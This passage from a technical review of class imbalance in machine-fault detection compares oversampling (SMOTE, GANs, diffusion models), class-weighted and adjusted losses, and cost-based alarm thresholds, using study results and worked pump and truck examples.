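For λ = 0.5, the interpolated wave has 0.71 times the original amplitude when the two waves are a quarter of a cycle apart. When they are half a cycle apart, the amplitude is zero and the new "faulty" window contains no signal. Damaged bearings produce a series of sharp clicks. Averaging two series that don't line up gives twice as many clicks at half the height, which looks like a different kind of damage. The neighbour search tends to pick windows that line up, but among a few dozen faults there may be none. It is safer to interpolate features that don't depend on when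 the window starts, such as the energy in each frequency band.

When most of the data are faulty, SMOTE creates normal examples rather than faulty ones. A synthetic point halfway between two operating modes of a chemical plant may be a state in which the plant never runs safely, but SMOTE labels it normal, and the classifier may then miss real faults near it. Undersampling is easier to justify because faults are plentiful, but it should sample each fault type separately so that it doesn't remove a rare one.

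Developers seldom check where their synthetic points fall. Intharah and colleagues found that only 6 of 71 empirical studies examined the resampled data directly. They describe a simple check by Hassanat's group. The developer sets aside some majority examples before oversampling, then counts the synthetic points that lie closer to one of these than to any other real example. Hassanat's group found many such points, but no other group appears to have repeated the work.

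### Examples from a generative model

A generative model learns what faulty data look like and then produces new examples. The type most common in fault diagnosis is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial window. The discriminator D receives real and artificial windows and outputs the probability that a window is real. Zareapoor, Shamsolmoali and Yang (2020), in *Oversampling Adversarial Network for Class-Imbalanced Fault Diagnosis*, give the standard objective:

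min over G, max over D of E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real window and E is the average. Training adjusts D to raise this quantity and G to lower it, so the artificial windows gradually become harder to distinguish from real ones.

GANs are difficult to train. At first the real and artificial windows hardly overlap, and the original objective then gives the generator almost no gradient. *A Safe-Domain Generative Adversarial Network with Swin Transformer* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a common variant based on the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. This distance keeps changing even when the distributions don't overlap, so the generator still has a gradient to follow. The method also converts each vibration signal into an image of its frequencies over time, which should reduce the phase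 problem.

Mislabelled faults do harm because the generator learns to imitate them too. Lai's group compares each example with its three nearest neighbours and rejects it if any of them has a different label. The group then applies the same test to one of those neighbours, and normally uses the example only if both pass. A genuine fault in its early stages may look almost normal and fail the test, so the filter could remove some of the most useful examples.

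Training a diffusion model, by contrast, involves adding noise to real examples in many small steps until only noise is left, and teaching a network to estimate the noise at each step. To create a new example, the model starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step.

Neither type of model can learn much from a dozen faults. A generator that met its training objective perfectly would reproduce only the dozen windows it was trained on, which amounts to random oversampling. Any variety comes from an imperfect fit, and a dozen examples are too few to check whether that variety is realistic. Generated examples also do not make estimates more precise. The average vibration of 12 independent faults has a standard error of 0.29 standard deviations, and generating 10,000 windows from those 12 would not reduce it.

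New information has to come from another source, such as a simulator, similar machines or the normal data. Zareapoor and colleagues warn that a generator trained on few faults may produce near-identical samples and cause overfitting, so their generator learns from a mixture of normal and faulty data. On the pump, the normal windows could supply realistic background noise and speed variations, but only recordings of leaking seals show how a leaking seal differs from a sound one.

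There is little independent evidence on generative oversamplers. Intharah and colleagues counted 561 papers that propose one, 418 of them since 2023, but found no broad study that compared them with both SMOTE and no resampling, used strong classifiers, and measured calibration. The closest is a study of ten rebalancing strategies by Sakho's group (2026), which includes deep generative and diffusion models. On most of its 13 datasets, a strong classifier without rebalancing was competitive.

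### Tests on neural networks

The best-known evidence for oversampling in neural networks comes from image recognition. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski removed images from balanced datasets to create imbalance ratios of up to 5,000 (*A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, 2017). They trained 22,500 networks for the handwritten-digit experiments alone, and measured the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the classes, on balanced test sets.

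On the digits and on CIFAR-10, random oversampling was the best method in almost every setting. It worked best when it removed the imbalance completely, and the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow. Undersampling often did worse than using no remedy. The CIFAR-10 scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test set to pick the best of eight training runs.

The advantage disappeared on ImageNet, a much harder set with 1,000 classes. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve in per cent. The last row is an average of three runs.

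| Rare classes | Imbalance ratio | No resampling | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 99.41 | 99.35 | 96.85 |
| 800 | 50 | 96.31 | 95.06 | 94.98 |
| 900 | 100 | 90.42 | 88.31 | 85.39 |

Buda and colleagues caution that differences of one or two points may be due to chance. But at a ratio of 100, the three runs without resampling scored 90.1 to 90.7 and the three with oversampling scored 88.2 to 88.4, so oversampling probably lowered the scores there.

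More recent tests are less favourable. Mustapha and colleagues trained networks on 30 two-class datasets, then again after random oversampling. With oversampling, the networks generally recognised more of the minority class but usually less of the majority class, a trade-off that lowering the alarm threshold also produces. They still missed many minority examples where the imbalance was high. The study reports only accuracy and the recognition rate for each class, so its results don't show whether the networks also became better at ranking minority examples above majority ones.

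Intharah and colleagues tested SMOTE on TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tabular data. Across 38 tasks, SMOTE made the model worse on every measure, lowering the area under the ROC curve by a median of 0.017 and the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.032. A pretrained model relies less on the training set than an ordinary network does, so this result may not apply to a small network trained from scratch.

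### The evidence for SMOTE and its variants

Researchers have proposed hundreds of variants of SMOTE. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey by Intharah and colleagues, breaks the original method into six decisions and records which of these each of 36 variants changes. The last column gives the number of variants that change each decision.

| Decision | Original SMOTE | Example of a variant | Variants |
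|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples serve as seeds | All, with equal weight | Borderline-SMOTE prefers those near the other class | 24 |
| How many points each seed gets | The same number | ADASYN gives more to seeds with many majority neighbours | 21 |
| Which neighbour to pair with | One of the five nearest | Cluster-SMOTE stays within a cluster | 22 |
| Where to put the new point | Anywhere on the line between them | Safe-Level-SMOTE keeps it nearer the safer end | 13 |
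| What to remove afterwards | Nothing | SMOTE-Tomek deletes pairs that straddle the boundary | 12 |
| When to create points | Once, before training | SMOTEBoost repeats the step during training | 8 |

The new methods nearly always perform best in the papers that propose them. In the survey, the proposed method outperformed plain SMOTE in 79.0% of 1,395 published comparisons, excluding ties. Of 69 studies that proposed a method for imbalanced data, 68 reported it as the best overall.

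These results are weak evidence, because 35 of the 71 empirical studies chose their settings by looking at the evaluation data. Only one study compared its method with class weighting, and only three with moving the decision threshold. Recent variants change 3.6 design decisions on average, so when one wins, it is unclear which change helped. The proposed methods did win more often on datasets whose minority examples lie near or among the majority examples, which is the situation some of these methods target.

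Independent tests show smaller gains. Kovács (2019) tested 85 oversamplers on 104 datasets with four types of classifier, including a small neural network. The best variant for each classifier beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in mean ROC area. Plain SMOTE beat no resampling on average for all four classifiers, raising a decision tree's mean ROC area from 0.812 to 0.881. The study did not include a strong tree ensemble or a tuned threshold. In 2022, Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested strong classifiers as well as weak ones and found that balancing helped only the weak ones.

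The survey's own benchmark covers six types of classifier on 106 datasets, or 636 combinations. It has no neural network. The share of combinations in which SMOTE beat no resampling depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | SMOTE better than no resampling |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC area | 49.7% |
| Precision-recall area | 34.3% |

The first two measures depend on the threshold and the last two only on the ranking. Intharah and colleagues attribute the difference to the shift in the fault-rate term. In the vibration example, balancing the data raises the G-mean from 0.31 to 0.84 but doesn't change the ROC area. If a paper reports only G-mean, readers therefore can't tell whether a classifier is better or just raises more alarms.

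With the two strongest classifiers, random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the decision threshold without resampling beat SMOTE by about 0.04 in G-mean. This comparison somewhat favours threshold tuning, because the researchers tuned the threshold for G-mean but left it at 0.5 with SMOTE. Ranking measures don't depend on a threshold, and SMOTE showed no significant gain on them with either classifier. In a further test of nine simple SMOTE variants on 42 tasks, none differed from plain SMOTE by more than 0.002 in median area under the ROC or precision-recall curve.

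### Damage to the probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the windows with a p of 0.2 are faulty. Balancing the training data worsens calibration, and the log-odds formula predicts by how much for random over- and undersampling. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this effect for logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*.

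One study trained models on data from 2,695 women with ovarian tumours, 19.2% of them malignant, and tested them on another 674. Its main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every predicted log-odds to correct the average prediction. Ideally this is zero, and without resampling it was about 0.05. In theory, balancing the classes moves it to ln(0.192/0.808), or −1.44. The measured values ranged from −1.32 with SMOTE to −1.50 with undersampling.

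Simulations with other event rates also match the formula:

| Event rate | Predicted intercept after balancing | Median intercept in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Resampling gave these models no benefit that a different threshold could not provide. It did not improve their ROC areas, and undersampling often lowered them. On the tumour data, the unmodified model detected about 30% of the cancers at a threshold of 0.5. Resampling raised this to roughly 70–75%, as did lowering the threshold to 0.192 without resampling. Relying on the resampled models' probabilities would lead to operations on too many women. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, using these models was worse than treating nobody.

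Later work extended the result beyond logistic regression. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations by Carriero's group with several machine learning algorithms, in which models trained without a correction for imbalance were always calibrated as well as or better than models trained with one. According to Intharah and colleagues, recalibration could not always undo the harm to calibration in those simulations. They also report that in *Tipping the Balance*'s own results, which cover ten clinical datasets and more than 600,000 patients, resampling did not systematically improve ranking and consistently worsened calibration. None of the 71 studies in the survey's collection had measured calibration.

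*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed fault rates across ten bins of predictions. The error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with random oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. For gradient boosting, it grew steadily with the amount of SMOTE oversampling, from 0.082 with none to 0.089 at full balance.

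The increase in error from SMOTE looks small here partly because four of the five datasets had imbalance ratios of 3.2 or less. On the fifth, with a ratio of 70, the error rose from 0.008 to 0.019 with SMOTE and to 0.395 with undersampling. Liu attributes the 0.395 mainly to the training set having only about 50 examples, because a balanced random subsample of that size gave almost the same error. But undersampling also produces a balanced random subsample, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training set's size from that of the changed fault rate.

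If resampling had changed only the fault rate, a formula called prior correction could undo its effect on the predicted probabilities. For the pump, the formula would subtract 4.6 from each log-odds, which turns a predicted fault probability of 0.88 back into 0.07. Liu applied prior correction to gradient boosting after SMOTE. The error went from 0.090 to 0.096, which was not a significant change, though it more than doubled on one dataset.

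Liu's explanation is that SMOTE also changes what the minority class looks like, which the formula doesn't allow for. The trees may also have learned the balanced fault rate only near the synthetic points, in which case the formula would correct most predictions for a shift they don't have. The error of 0.019 after SMOTE at a ratio of 70, compared with 0.395 after undersampling, supports this. The same could happen in a large neural network that memorises its synthetic faults, but Liu did not test neural networks.

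Fitting a correction on held-out data worked better. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's probabilities to the observed outcomes, reduced the error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. But it also reduced the ROC area from 0.867 to 0.848, just below the 0.850 without resampling, partly because 30% of the training data was held out to fit the curve. The study did not test Platt scaling without SMOTE, so it doesn't show whether resampling before recalibrating is better than recalibrating alone.

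### Where resampling still has a case

Resampling most clearly helps weak classifiers that must give a yes-or-no answer. It may improve both the ranking and the detection rate of a single decision tree or a small network on a cheap sensor module. Kovács found that a small neural network scored higher on average with SMOTE, and SMOTE also helped a small neural network in a comparison on 45 tasks. Such gains need to be compared with those from giving the same network a better threshold.

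Neural networks can also benefit from balanced batches. In ordinary training on the pump data, 53% of batches of 64 windows contain no fault. Drawing 32 faulty and 32 normal windows for each batch ensures that the network always sees both classes, and Francazi's group found that equal batches prevented the initial drop in performance on the minority class. However, each faulty window then appears about 50 times in 156 batches, so the network may memorise it. Using eight faulty windows per batch would reduce this repetition.

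Balanced sampling can be applied to only part of a network. Intharah and colleagues describe work in which Kang's group trained a network on the natural class proportions, then retrained only its last part on balanced samples. This worked better than balancing from the start. Buda and colleagues had tried the opposite order, training on balanced data first and then adjusting the last layer on the original data. Their results usually fell between those of oversampling and no remedy.

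Undersampling makes sense when normal data are so plentiful that training takes too long. The 2025 hard-drive records contain 4,317 failures in 115.6 million drive-days. Keeping ten normal records per failure leaves about 47,500 records, and by Wang's theorem this should reduce precision only slightly. The prior correction is suitable because random undersampling changes only the fault rate. With a few dozen failures instead of thousands, the time saved would seldom justify discarding normal data.

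In each of these cases, the engineer should split the data before resampling and leave the test set at its original proportions.

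## Does weighting the classes in the loss help?

Class weighting multiplies each example's training loss by a factor that depends on its class, usually larger for the minority class. Like resampling, it makes a detector flag more faults at a threshold of 0.5. The effect can wear off with long training, because a network large enough to fit every training example eventually reaches nearly the same solution with or without weights. Several modified loss functions are meant to work better, and some do on image benchmarks, but much of their gain also comes from shifting the threshold.

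### The weighted loss and what it aims for

The weighted cross-entropy loss is

(1/N) × Σ ω(yᵢ) × ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss of window i and ω(yᵢ) is the weight of its class. Inverse-frequency weights are ω(c) = N/(K × n_c), where K is the number of classes and n_c is the number of examples in class c. On the pump data, a normal window gets a weight of 10,000/(2 × 9,900) = 0.505 and a faulty one gets 10,000/(2 × 100) = 50. The total weight is then 5,000 for each class. Only the ratio between the weights, 99, affects where the minimum lies.

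Since each class has half the total weight, the weighted loss is the average of the two classes' mean losses. With unlimited data, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis note, minimising it therefore gives the best balanced accuracy. For readings of which a fraction q are faulty, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

Weighting faults 99 times as heavily as normal examples adds ln(99), or about 4.6, to the log-odds, which cancels the −4.6 that comes from the 1% fault rate. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a true fault probability of 1%. The table shows the effect in the vibration example with means of 0 and 2. It also includes weights based on the square root of the class frequency, which have a ratio of about 10.

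| Weight ratio | Added to the log-odds | Equivalent threshold without weights | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 9.7% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 84.1% | 15.9% |

As with resampling, weighting doesn't change the ranking of the windows, so in this ideal case an engineer could get the same alarms by training without weights and lowering the threshold.

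### Why the effect can vanish

If a network classifies a faulty window correctly with log-odds z, the loss is roughly e^−z. Weighting that loss by 99 gives e^−(z − 4.6), which is the same as lowering the log-odds by 4.6. Once a network classifies every training window correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its outputs, and the 4.6 matters less as the outputs grow.

Suppose the highest normal vibration level in the training set is 2 and the lowest faulty level is 6. A simple detector computes z = a(x − c), where x is the level, c is the alarm level and a is the steepness. Once a is large, the two windows nearest the boundary dominate the loss, and the best alarm level is approximately

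c = 4 − 4.6/(2a).

With a = 5 the alarm level is 3.54, and with a = 50 it is 3.95. As a increases, the level approaches 4, which is halfway between the classes and is also where training without weights ends up.

Researchers had already proved that the effect of class weights can fade with training in linear networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested this on ordinary networks, training them to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, similar to the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random initialization.

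They then removed images from one class and weighted the loss to compensate. Removing the images clearly changed the predictions, but the weights did not rebalance them. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change the main result, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

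Weight decay restored part of the effect that class weights had lost, probably because it stops the outputs from growing indefinitely. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also restored some of it, for reasons that are less clear. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. This is awkward for the engineer, because the effect of a class weight then depends on the strength of the weight decay, an apparently unrelated penalty.

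The effect of class weights can also take a long time to fade. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. The weights may therefore still strongly affect a monitoring network that trains for a few dozen epochs.

### Weights as learning speeds

If class weights don't change the result at the end of training, their benefit must come earlier. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analysed how weights affect the speed at which linear models converge. Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the benefit more specifically with a small-scale model, in which a network trained without class weights takes √R times as long to tell minority classes apart as it does to tell majority classes apart, where R is the imbalance ratio.

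Weights change the learning time of a distinction from 1/σ to 1/(σλ), where σ is its singular value and λ is a factor set by the weights. With square-root weights, λ is √R times as large for the minority distinctions as for the majority ones, where R is the imbalance ratio, so the network learns both kinds at the same time. The slowest distinction of all then takes 1.29 times as long as the fastest when R = 99, and never more than 1.41 times as long for any R. By the same formulas, full inverse-frequency weights overcorrect, so the network learns the minority distinctions first.

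The real network in their digit experiment did well even with full inverse-frequency weights at a ratio of 10. It improved on all four classes together and could classify them by step 70, compared with step 183 without weights. The theory describes only the training data, so it doesn't show that square-root weights give the best detector.

It also doesn't cover a two-class detector, where the weights act on the output bias instead. When all the pump network's outputs are 0.5, the normal windows contribute 0.99 × 0.505 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the bias gradient and the faulty ones contribute −0.01 × 50 × 0.5 = −0.25. These cancel, so the initial slide towards "normal" doesn't happen, at least on average.

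In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) got better results by adding the weights late, which seems to contradict the case for early weighting. They trained without weights until the step size was due to drop, then continued with weights and smaller steps. On iNaturalist, a set of 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species, this reduced the error from 42.9% to 36.3%.

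They found that networks learned better features without weights than with them. They suggest that the second stage mostly adjusts the boundary between classes, but acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. The two results are compatible if early weights help a network fit the minority class sooner but do not help it learn general features. In both cases, the weights act for a limited time, before their effect can fade.

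### Choosing the weights

Inverse-frequency weights treat every example as equally informative. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that later examples of a class add less, because they increasingly resemble those already collected. They suppose that a class has M distinct prototypes and that each new example either duplicates something already covered or adds one unit. After n examples, the expected coverage is

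E = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), with β = (M − 1)/M.

The class-balanced loss weights each class by 1/E, where E is the effective number of samples, instead of by 1/n, where n is the actual number. With β = 0 the classes have equal weights, and as β approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency. On the pump data, the rarer class gets 1.6 times the weight of the more common class at β = 0.99, 10.5 times at β = 0.999 and 63 times at β = 0.9999.

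The idea suits monitoring data, where neighbouring windows are often near-duplicates. But the formula uses the same M for every class, and it doesn't distinguish between 100 windows from one damaged bearing and 100 windows from different bearings. With β = 0.999, both sets count as 95 effective examples.

In their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues start from the desired result and work back to the weights, which makes the choice an inverse problem. Because an evenly spread last layer requires equal average losses, they look for weights that make the weighted losses equal, without straying too far from some initial weights w₀. If L is the loss of a class and L̄ is the average over classes, each weight minimises

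(wL − L̄)² + α(w − w₀)²,

and the solution is w = (L̄L + αw₀)/(L² + α). The program recalculates it for every batch. A second factor raises the weight of classes that appear in few batches.

The table shows the accuracy of these schemes on the balanced test set of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Weights | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
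| Inverse frequency | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Inverse square root | 47.9% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Class-balanced | 48.1% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Inverse problem | 52.6% | 47.9% | 43.1% |

Inverse-frequency weights helped at an imbalance ratio of 50 and did serious harm at 200. The inverse-problem method did best, but the reason is unclear. With α = 0 its formula becomes w = L̄/L, so a class with twice the average loss gets a weight of 0.5. This makes the weighted losses equal, but training then puts less emphasis on the class the network handles worst. On the pump data, the second factor at its natural setting would at most roughly double the relative weight of the faults, because 47% of batches of 64 windows contain a fault. The method may do little for a two-class detector, but the study did not test one.

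Other studies on the same photographs found conflicting results for the simpler schemes. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) reports that, at a ratio of 100, inverse-frequency weights raised accuracy from 38.8% to 40.5%. Cao and colleagues found that class-balanced weights lowered it from 38.3% to 34.0%. The effect of a given set of weights evidently depends on details of the training.

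In the experiment closest to fault detection, which has two classes, Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews and trained a network to tell positive from negative. Weighting reduced the error on negative reviews from 70.8% to 42.1% and raised the error on positive ones from 2.9% to 5.2%. Balanced accuracy improved greatly, but they did not try a different threshold on the unweighted network, which might have improved it as much.

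### Focal, margin and logit-adjusted losses

Three other losses do more than multiply each class's loss by a constant. In the formulas, y is the correct class, p_y is its predicted probability, z_y is the network's output for it, n_y is its number of training examples and π_y is its share of the training set.

| Loss | Formula for one example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Focal | −(1 − p_y)^γ × ln(p_y) | Reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well |
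| Margin (LDAM) | −ln(e^(z_y − Δ_y) / (e^(z_y − Δ_y) + Σ e^(z_j))), summed over the other classes j, with Δ_y = C/n_y^(1/4) | Requires a wider margin for rarer classes |
| Logit-adjusted | −ln(e^(z_y + τ ln π_y) / Σ e^(z_j + τ ln π_j)), summed over all classes j | Adds the log class frequency to the outputs during training |

The focal loss comes from object detection, where most of an image is background that is easy to classify. With γ = 2, a window with p_y = 0.9 keeps 1% of its ordinary loss and one with p_y = 0.1 keeps 81%. This weighting depends on p_y rather than on the class, so rare faults benefit only because they tend to be hard to classify.

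The focal loss uses the same formula for both labels, so with unlimited data the output still crosses 0.5 exactly where half the readings are faulty. Alarms set at that threshold then stay the same, but the probabilities are distorted. If 1% of readings are faulty, the output that minimises the loss with γ = 2 is about 0.15. The measured gains are usually small. Wang and colleagues found gains of 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points, and Cao and colleagues found almost none on a ten-class set. An engineer can also multiply the focal loss by class weights.

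The margin loss is the one that Cao and colleagues proposed. A margin is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example of a class. In their analysis, the upper limit on the balanced error of a two-class problem grows with

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two margins (unrelated to the focal γ). Moving the boundary widens one margin at the expense of the other, and the sum is smallest when each margin is proportional to n^(−1/4). For the pump, the faulty class should have a margin 3.15 times as wide as the normal one. If the nearest training examples lie at vibration levels of 2 and 6, the alarm level should be 2.96 instead of 4. On iNaturalist, the margin loss reduced the error from 42.9% to 35.4%, and adding weights late in training reduced it further to 32.0%.

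The right size for the margin depends on the scale of the outputs. Cao's group rescales the features and the last layer's weight vectors to length 1, so each output is a cosine between −1 and 1. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) warns that a margin set for cosines means something quite different once the outputs have been multiplied by a scale factor. If the factor is 30, a margin of 0.1 on the cosine corresponds to 3 on the scaled output.

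*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) derives the third loss from Bayes' rule. With τ = 1, the training program adds ln(0.01) = −4.6 to the pump network's fault output and ln(0.99) = −0.01 to its normal output. The sum has to match the posterior probability, so the network learns only the evidence term. The program omits the additions when the network is in use. With unlimited data, this loss gives the best balanced accuracy, as inverse-frequency weights do. The margin loss does not guarantee this when classes overlap.

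They compared the method with training a network in the ordinary way and then subtracting the same terms from its outputs. For two classes, this subtraction amounts to moving the threshold. The table gives balanced errors.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adjusted after training | Adjusted during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
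| ImageNet | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

Adjusting after training achieved 61% to 94% of the improvement. In the model from *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025), training with the adjusted loss is equivalent to training normally and then changing the output biases.

*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares six losses for identifying cell types from gene activity. Logit adjustment found more of the rare cells but had the lowest precision on them, which also suggests a threshold shift. The class-balanced and margin losses each raised precision by 0.03, and they raised the detection rate by 0.05 and 0.04 respectively. These gains are modest, but a threshold shift alone would normally raise one measure and lower the other.

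### Which adjustments survive long training

Class weights lose their effect because they are worth a fixed 4.6 units of log-odds. Logit adjustment acts on the outputs directly, but Kini and colleagues proved that it loses its effect too, at least for linear models that can separate the training classes. With logit adjustment, the loss of a faulty pump window is ln(1 + 99e^−z). For large z this is almost exactly 99e^−z, the same as with a weight of 99. Both methods lead to the same solution as training without them.

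A multiplicative factor does change the final solution. If the loss uses z/3 for faulty windows and z for normal ones, training can even out the two losses only by making the faulty margin three times as wide. With the nearest normal example at 2 and the nearest faulty one at 6, the alarm level settles at 3 and stays there however large the outputs become. The drawback is that the network initially learns the faulty class more slowly, because when z is near zero, dividing it by 3 also divides the gradient of the faulty windows by 3. Adding a constant to the outputs compensates for this, and the vector-scaling loss proposed by Kini's group combines both changes.

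Their tests on real networks only partly match the theory. The table shows accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 test images after training at an imbalance ratio of 100. In the first column, the training class sizes decline gradually, and in the second, half the classes are large and half are small.

| Loss | Gradual | Two sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 72.6% | 67.3% |
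| Logit-adjusted (additive) | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Multiplicative | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Vector-scaling (both) | 80.8% | 79.1% |

The additive adjustment did better than the multiplicative one here and in both tests on CIFAR-100, although in theory its effect should have faded during training. Training probably stopped too soon for that to happen. In a related experiment, a network with multiplicative factors had fitted only about 93% of its training images after 200 epochs, and adding the additive constants helped. After 300 epochs, the constants made little difference. The comparison also favours the adjusted losses because the researchers tuned the losses' settings on the test images.

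Bounding the outputs also keeps an additive term effective. The margin loss uses cosines, which cannot exceed 1, so a fixed margin remains substantial relative to the output. Weight decay has a similar but weaker effect.

### Practical failures

Large weights magnify labelling errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 99 normal windows are mislabelled as faults alongside the pump's 100 real faults. In ordinary training, these false faults have 1% of the total weight. With inverse-frequency weights, each of the 199 windows labelled faulty has a weight of 25, and the false faults have a quarter of the total. The focal loss can make this worse because it gives more weight to examples that are hard to classify, and a mislabelled window stays hard. Cui and colleagues describe this as a known side effect of such weighting.

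Large weights also make the gradient erratic. At the start of training on the pump data, the output-bias gradient is +0.25 for a batch of 64 windows with no faults, −0.14 if the batch has one fault, and −0.93 if it has three. The gradient averages zero across batches, but it varies about 25 times as much as it does without weights. Cao and colleagues cite this kind of instability as a known problem under extreme imbalance. Smaller steps, less extreme weights or batches with a fixed number of faults reduce it. Logit adjustment avoids the largest jumps because the derivative of a window's loss with respect to z never exceeds 1 in size, whereas a weight of 50 allows it to reach 50.

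Weighting spoils calibration in the same way as resampling. Menon and colleagues state that a network trained with their loss estimates probabilities as if the classes were balanced, rather than at their actual frequencies. The prior correction fixes this only if the network has fully learned the shift that the weights introduce. If the effect of the weights has partly faded, the correction makes the fault probabilities too low, so an engineer should check the corrected probabilities on held-out data with the plant's fault rate.

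Engineers can also correct for the imbalance twice by mistake. An engineer who balances the pump data by resampling and keeps the weight ratio of 99 adds 9.2 to the log-odds instead of 4.6. In the vibration example, this raises the false alarm rate from 15.9% to 90%. The mistake is easy to overlook when software balances batches automatically.

*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. Overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but on the most common classes it fell from 62.4% to 48.7%.

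### When faults are the majority

Inverse-frequency weights favour whichever class is smaller. In the Tennessee Eastman training files, where 91.4% of the samples are faulty, a normal sample gets a weight of 5.8 and a faulty one 0.55. In the vibration example, these weights reduce the false alarm rate from 57% to 15.9% but raise the share of missed faults from 1.4% to 15.9%.

The class counts alone can't show whether that is an improvement, because it also depends on how common faults are in the plant. If they are as common as in the training data, the weights make a false alarm count 10.7 times as much as a missed fault, although a missed fault is probably the more serious error. If faults are rare in the plant, extra weight on normal samples is reasonable, because the machine is healthy much more often there than in the training set.

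Inverse-frequency weighting can raise the weight of normal samples in a fault detector but lower it in a diagnostic network trained on the same data. In the extended Tennessee Eastman simulations, 30% of samples are normal and each of the 28 fault types makes up 2.5%. A two-class detector would give each normal sample a weight of 1.7. A diagnostic network with 29 classes would give each normal sample a weight of 0.11 and each faulty sample 1.4. The normal class would then have 1/29 of the total weight, as if the plant were faulty about 97% of the time. An engineer who wants few false alarms from such a network should set the weight of the normal class separately and use inverse-frequency weights only among the faults.

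## Is moving the alarm threshold enough?

Moving the threshold is often enough. A network that scores faulty windows higher than normal ones can miss most faults at a threshold of 0.5 and catch them at a lower one, without retraining. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how common faults are in the plant, and the training data contain neither figure. Moving the threshold does not help if the network never learned to recognise a fault.

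### The threshold that costs least

Suppose a window has a fault probability of p. An alarm wastes the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and silence incurs the cost of a missed fault with probability p. The alarm is cheaper on average if (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm is less than p × cost of a missed fault, so the threshold should be

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fault).

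A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if both errors cost the same.

*IDA 2016 Challenge* (2016), the instructions for a competition that used the Scania truck data, sets the cost of an unnecessary workshop check at 10 and the cost of missing a faulty truck, which may break down, at 500. The alarm threshold that minimises expected cost is then a fault probability of 10/510, or about 0.02. Of 51 trucks with exactly this probability, one is faulty on average, and checking the 50 healthy ones costs 500, the same as missing the faulty one.

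The fault rate doesn't appear in the formula because p already reflects it. The table applies the Scania costs to 10,000 windows from the vibration example, with means of 0 and 2 and a fault rate of 1%.

| Threshold | Vibration level | Missed faults | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | – | 100 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 0.50 | 3.30 | 90 | 5 | 45,200 |
| 0.02 | 1.34 | 26 | 890 | 21,700 |
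| 0.01 | 1.00 | 16 | 1,571 | 23,600 |

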